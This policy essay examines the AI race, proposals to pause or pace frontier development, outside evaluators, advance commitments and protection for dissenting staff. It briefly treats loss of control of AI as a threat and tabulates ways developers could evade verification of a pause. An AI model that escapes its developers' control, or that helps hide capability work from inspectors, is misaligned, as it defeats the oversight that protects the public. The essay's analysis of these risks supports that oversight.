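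Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to think a preventive war is unlikely soon. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another's data centres over a technology that seems harmless. War would become more plausible if an intelligence explosion were obvious to everyone, which is also when the two governments would have the least time to negotiate.

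They consider loss of control potentially far worse than the other two dangers. A race would leave less time to make AI pursue the goals its designers intend, divert money from that work, and encourage secrecy. Countries would also disagree about when a system was safe, so the least cautious country might decide for everybody.

The paper's most disputed claim is that China does not yet seem to be racing to superintelligence. Neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese leaders don't publicly talk or act as if they are trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies, which benefit from policies that favour speed. If the United States races anyway, China may decide it must too.

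This evidence justifies doubt about a Chinese sprint, but doesn't rule one out. Public statements are easy to make, and the Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme in secret. Companies that profit from warning of a Chinese sprint may still be right. China could also overtake the United States without aiming for superintelligence, by steadily improving commercial models. But an American president who ordered a sprint without asking for evidence of a Chinese one would be making an avoidable mistake, as American officials did over the missile gap.

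### Would a slowdown hand China the lead?

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. He argued that a comfortable American lead would be good for safety because the United States could use part of it to pause at the most dangerous stage and work on control. It could also negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. Without a lead, stopping would mean being overtaken by an authoritarian state.

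Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and then either accepted American rules or was defeated with tolerable losses. The American government would also have to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. This last point is the most damaging, because Aschenbrenner argues for building a lead and then using some of it to slow down, which doesn't support a government that refuses to slow down at any stage.

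How much lead time the United States could give up depends on how far ahead it is. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap had not closed by September. Xiaomi reported that its newest model, the leading Chinese open model at the time, scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

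If China is seven months behind and keeps going at full speed, a three-month American pause would leave the United States four months ahead, and a nine-month pause would leave it two months behind. The measured gap is therefore evidence against the claim that any slowdown would give China the lead, though it does suggest that a long one would, unless China slowed down too.

An American pause might shrink the country's lead over China less than it seems, because Chinese developers learn from American models and might slow down too. The White House has accused Chinese groups of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale". If they can copy each advance within months, going faster gains the United States little, and better security would protect its lead more effectively. But self-improving AI would make a pause riskier. If China automated AI research during the pause, it might make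 a year's progress in a few months, and the United States might never catch up.

Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Suppose a three-month pause lowers the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 8% but raises the chance that China takes the lead from 10% to 15%. The pause is worthwhile if losing control would be more than two and a half times as bad as a Chinese lead. Someone who expects loss of control to cause human extinction, and a Chinese lead to result in an unpleasant but survivable world, should easily accept the pause. Someone who expects a Chinese lead to result in a permanent global dictatorship might not accept it.

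American officials can learn a good deal about China's position in AI. Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so anyone can download and test them. Officials can also count large data centres, and they have records of legal chip sales. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, according to licensing documents, and that none had shipped by then. Smuggling and overseas rental make such records incomplete.

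American officials know much less about China's unreleased models and its leaders' intentions than about the models it has released. Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne. If he is right, a shortage of computing power will make it harder for China to exploit an American pause, and the United States has more time than its officials usually suggest.

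### Restricting in haste

A government could also make the opposite mistake and pass a badly designed restriction after a shock, such as a deadly cyberattack by AI agents. Legislators under pressure to act quickly would probably start from bills that already exist.

According to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would halt work on any AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process was running. Violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The EU uses the same threshold to identify models that need extra testing, so a poorly chosen number there means some paperwork for a company. Under the bill, the threshold would determine which projects have to stop.

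By most estimates GPT-4 passed that threshold in 2023, so the pause would cover many models far weaker than today's best. It could also miss dangerous models later. If software efficiency keeps tripling each year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 0.9 × 10²⁵ in two years, just under the limit. The pause would bind only developers subject to American law, and it would last until the review was set up. If that took three years, China could overtake the United States.

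Frazier's broader argument against precaution is that AI companies learn to make their models safer by releasing them and correcting what goes wrong, so a law that prevents release also prevents this learning. The argument is good for faults that are small and easy to reverse, but much weaker for a failure that nobody could correct afterwards.

Supporters of a pause think it would prevent hasty laws. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt frontier AI development, told the Associated Press that stopping would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good legislation. He may be right if the pause has a fixed end and other countries join it. An open-ended pause in one country would put lawmakers under a new deadline, because pressure to lift it would grow as rivals caught up.

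Acting after a shock isn't always a mistake, though. The Commerce Department issued its November rule during a scandal, but Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips abroad, and the rule is interim, so the department can revise it. For now the Sanders and Casar bill remains in committee, and hasty restriction is the less immediate danger in Washington. Hasty restriction would become more likely if Congress passed nothing until after a disaster, because legislators would then have to choose between a bill they had never properly examined and doing nothing.

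## What could help decision makers avoid these mistakes?

Better checks inside OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have prevented the agent attacks of 2026. But internal checks can't make it safe for a company to stop training while its rivals continue. That requires agreements that companies and governments can verify. A company can reduce its own errors of judgment by giving outsiders access, setting release conditions well before the deadline, and protecting staff who object.

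### Preparing to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition in which AI employees complained of intense competitive pressure, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its signatories think the world lacks both the technology and the institutions to do this, and they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

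The petition *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures in an early copy and 1,386 in a later one. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a rough count from late July that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. He notes that xAI was conspicuously missing.

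The signatories disagree about what should happen next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants developers to coordinate a slowdown, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines mainly wants everyone to recognise that they may need one. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. He still signed because he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The petition is therefore good evidence that senior researchers want the option of slowing down, but weaker evidence that they want to slow down now.

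A rough calculation shows why someone might want the option to pause without pausing now. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a pause will prove necessary, and that it would then prevent a loss of 200. A pause costs 50. Pausing now has an expected benefit of 60, for a net gain of 10. Spending 5 on preparation and pausing only if the danger becomes clear has the same expected benefit but costs 20 on average, for a net gain of 40. Preparing is the better choice unless the warning would come too late in more than two-thirds of the cases where a pause is necessary. Someone who expects AI to improve itself faster than anyone can react may therefore want to pause now, even if she accepts all the other numbers.

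### Slowing down together

A company that slows down alone can delay the frontier only by the length of its lead, because a rival at full speed will eventually overtake it. It may also lose customers and researchers to that rival.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators:** each frontier developer gives outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
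- **Democratic coordination:** developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- **Global coordination:** democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as both sides can verify them.

Amodei says calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He thinks current models are worth studying closely, and that an extra year or two to do so could greatly reduce the risk.

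Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, which makes it harder for companies to coordinate. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support. Since laws take time, he also wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A limit on measured progress would be hard to enforce. If a law capped progress at 1.5 times its old pace, for example, Anthropic could argue that it was complying, because METR's figures for the company fell on both sides of that limit, depending on the statistical assumptions. Inspectors could more easily enforce a limit on something they can count,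 such as the computing power a company gives to agents that do research without supervision.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes AI 2040: Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to stop all frontier research for a couple of years while people put safeguards in place. The economy would keep growing, because businesses are far from making full use of the AI they already have. Semafor's columnist finds the economics persuasive but compares the politics to a fairy tale, because the plan needs world leaders to set aside self-interest.

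American companies could probably manage a pause of a few months without China, but one of two years would outlast their lead.

### What outsiders would have to verify

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard, points out in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that "pausing AI" could mean stopping several different activities. A broader pause would require inspectors to see more.

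| What stops | How outsiders could check | How a developer could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing new models | Watch what customers can use | Use a new model privately for research |
| Large training runs | Monitor chips and data centres | Disguise training as ordinary use of a model |
| Research that makes AI more capable | Put inspectors inside companies | Call it safety research |
| All AI research | Inspect companies, universities and government laboratories | Continue in secret or abroad |

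Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk supported Amodei's call but said research itself was unlikely to slow. Musk said companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. A promise to do so would be the easiest to verify, but developers could still use new models in their own research.

Barak supports research on verification but worries that very intrusive inspection would concentrate power in inspectors' hands. A pause could also protect the leading companies, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured the countries that had already tested bombs. If the pause covered training but not sales, companies might compete even harder for customers until it ended. An agreement might still be worthwhile, but its terms would have to address these risks.

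Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, suggest that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and begin a coordinated pause if a model fails. This could help executives who disagree about the danger, because they might still agree on a test result that would change all their minds. But developers would have an incentive to choose easy tests, or to get as close as possible to failing without doing so, so somebody else would have to design and run the tests.

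Political leaders have shown little enthusiasm so far. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while restricting its access to chips. The restrictions could preserve the American lead that makes a short pause feasible, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that the pause is meant to keep China behind.

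### Evaluators inside the company

METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report came too late to affect the training of the next models. Evaluators who work inside a company could see problems in time to change a decision.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the main terms. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

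Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, thinks the comparison reflects badly on Anthropic, because large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Based on the July headcount that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic has more than 900 employees for each evaluator.

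A team of six evaluators is more likely to notice widespread carelessness at a company than to catch the one mistake that causes a disaster. Suppose they can examine only 5% of the important projects, chosen at random. They have a 5% chance of finding a single hidden fault, but if 20 projects each have a fault, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. They would do better by choosing the riskiest projects instead.

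Evaluators may also lack independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. METR also does not share the embedded team's work with its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. But an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its criticism. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the evaluators itself.

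OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment soon after Amodei announced it, which supports his theory of a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on others. Amodei says he encourages this by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. The theory works best for measures that put a company at little competitive disadvantage. OpenAI could copy embedded evaluators without falling behind its competitors, but copying a long pause would be much harder.

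But neither company has fully kept its promise. Mowshowitz says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators don't have truly employee-like access, because companies want to protect their intellectual property. In *AI #195* (2026), he calls OpenAI's evaluators only "somewhat embedded". Reuters found that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

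Evaluators also can't stop a release unless a law or the company's own rules connect their findings to the decision. Without that connection, they can only make it harder for executives to claim they didn't know about a danger.

### Promises made in advance

A company that decides in January which test results would delay its model doesn't have to decide in June, with a rival's launch a week away. Boeing's managers might have treated the warnings about MCAS differently if they had agreed beforehand that they would redesign the system if pilots took longer than a set time to respond.

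Such promises have a mixed record. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when competition made it hard to keep, which is the situation the pledge was for. According to William Saunders, a former OpenAI safety researcher, the first draft of OpenAI's safety framework did not say whether the company would release models it rated a Critical risk. When staff raised this, a senior executive asked whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others objected, and OpenAI committed not to release models rated High or Critical unless it could reduce the risk. But the chief executive still decided whether a model was safe enough, and could overrule the advisory group.

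OpenAI could argue that the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra met this commitment, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were good enough, and it wanted to sell Astra. A promise is stronger if someone outside the company decides whether the company has met the conditions.

Companies object that they can't foresee every situation, so a rigid promise may force them into a bad decision. They can deal with this by also promising how they would change it. For example, a company could agree to publish its reasons, let its evaluators comment and wait 90 days before a weaker promise took effect. The notice period would need to be longer than it takes to train a model. Otherwise the company could announce the change when training began and be free of the old promise by the time the model was ready.

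A company can also make a promise that depends on what its rivals do, such as pausing for three months if its two largest competitors do. It would lose nothing if they refused, and it would be telling them that it would not exploit their restraint. If all three companies made the same promise, each would still be waiting for the others, so they would also need to agree on a start date.

### Protecting people who object

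The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch spoke up, but nobody passed their objections on to the officials who could have postponed it. A company can make this less likely by letting staff take concerns directly to the board and by recording objections alongside the decision to release a model. METR has proposed letting evaluators interview staff in private, which would let employees raise doubts without going through their managers.

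Saunders says OpenAI made departing employees sign agreements that threatened them with losing shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI kept the agreements secret from current staff and began to withdraw them only after they became public. It has also lost the people most likely to object the next time, because many or all of those who had argued against releasing Critical models have since left. They may have had other reasons for leaving.

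Employees of AI companies can now criticise the race fairly openly. Seventy-six signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* added personal comments, some of them blunt. Employees probably find it harder to object to a particular launch that a colleague has spent a year preparing. Legal protection would help most in such cases. Saunders supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have protected employees who warned of critical harms even if their company had broken no law, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

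Protected dissent will sometimes lead to leaks and false alarms, which is the usual argument against it, but dissenters only get a hearing and can't veto a decision. If each hearing takes a day, and one objection in a hundred prevents a six-month pause, companies spend 100 days on hearings and save about 180.

Saunders also proposed eight principles, several of which address mistakes from earlier races:

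- Seek broad and legitimate authority for dangerous decisions, and don't give power to people whom nobody can hold accountable.
- Don't impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater.
- Before racing, work out how to stop. Most Manhattan Project scientists had no such plan when the German threat disappeared.
- Keep checking whether the rival is really racing, as American officials failed to do during the missile gap.
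- Compare the harm of a rival's victory with the danger of the race itself, and make a serious attempt at the alternatives.
- Notice when you can no longer keep to your own principles.

Saunders first suggested that benefits might have to be ten times as large as the risks. One reader replied that this would prevent honest developers from doing almost anything important. Saunders then moved towards asking for about 95% confidence that a decision would do more good than harm, after allowing for the decision maker's bias. Companies would still disagree about whether a release met that standard. But an executive will find it harder to fool herself if she has to write down her estimate and show it to people who don't profit from the release.

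### The case for moving quickly

Delay can also lead to deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that superintelligence could save many of them by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because they would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, it increases life expectancy when

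(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. With 40 years left on average, a person has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from AI is 20% now, waiting a year is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the risk to about 18% or less.

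In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. If the first six months of that work cut the risk from 20% to 12%, the next year cut it to 9%, and the year after that only to 8%, then by the same arithmetic the best pause would last a year and a half.

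Bostrom's conclusion in this paper depends on counting only people alive today. He notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be worthwhile if future generations also count. Someone who thinks extinction would be far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive should accept a much longer wait for a small reduction in risk.

Competition is the more immediate problem for Bostrom's strategy. A developer that rushes to AGI and then wants to pause will probably have rivals close behind, and if AI can rapidly improve itself, the developer would lose more ground by stopping than it would now. The pause Bostrom recommends would need the tools that *Pacing the Frontier* calls on governments to build. He and Amodei also disagree less than they seem to, since both want to slow down once researchers have systems worth studying, and Amodei thinks they already do.

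Other opponents doubt that AI companies need to slow down together. Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that they don't, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models, ETV Bharat reported. A company's own caution may be enough to prevent faults that drive away customers, but not harm that falls mostly on everyone else. Jensen Huang also opposed Amodei's call. His company, Nvidia, sells chips to most of the companies that would have to slow down, so his arguments should be examined carefully, but this doesn't make them wrong.

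Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build it first, that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If so, better ways to verify compliance could change his mind; otherwise, he and the supporters of a pause disagree about how dangerous AI is.

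Even people who want a pause should worry about a badly designed one. Bostrom lists many ways it could go wrong, and several suggest a remedy:

- If it comes too early and nothing happens, people may refuse to pause later. Tying it to test results would help.
- If it exempts national security, dangerous work may move to the military. An agreement would have to cover government projects too.
- If it was meant to be temporary, it may become permanent. A fixed end date would force governments to argue for any extension.
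- If it stops training but not research, better methods will accumulate and progress may jump when it ends. Lifting the limits gradually would spread out the jump.

### Planning for 2027, 2032 and 2045

Decision makers don't have to agree on a date for AGI before they act, because some steps are worthwhile whenever it comes.

| Step | AGI in 2027 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate agents properly during tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
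| Embed evaluators and protect dissent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write down conditions for releasing or pausing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Develop ways to verify a slowdown | Only if simple ones are ready within months | Yes | Yes |
| Pass a federal law that takes effect in 2029 | Too late | Yes | Yes |
| Pause frontier training now, with rivals | Yes, if the risk is high | Probably too early | Too early |
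| Start a project that needs ten years or more | Too late | Too late | Yes |

The steps in the first three rows cost little and reduce harm from the agents companies already have, so a company can't justify refusing to take them by saying AGI is decades away.

The value of a step that helps only if AGI arrives in a particular year depends on how likely that year is. Suppose a minister gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 40% in 2032 and 40% in 2045. A pause now would be worth 100, but only if AGI were coming in 2027, so its expected benefit is 20. That is less than its downside of 30, so she should not start one yet. She should, however, begin a ten-year project, such as Toby Ord's example of a European alternative to American AI, if it has a downside of 10 and would be worth 50 only if AGI came in 2045, because its expected benefit is also 20.

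A decision maker would be right to pause if the chance of AGI in 2027 rose above 30%. She can decide now what evidence would persuade her that the chance was that high, such as embedded evaluators reporting that AI was doing most of a company's research without supervision. She can also negotiate the terms of a pause before that evidence arrives, while neither her government nor its rivals know who would lose most by stopping.
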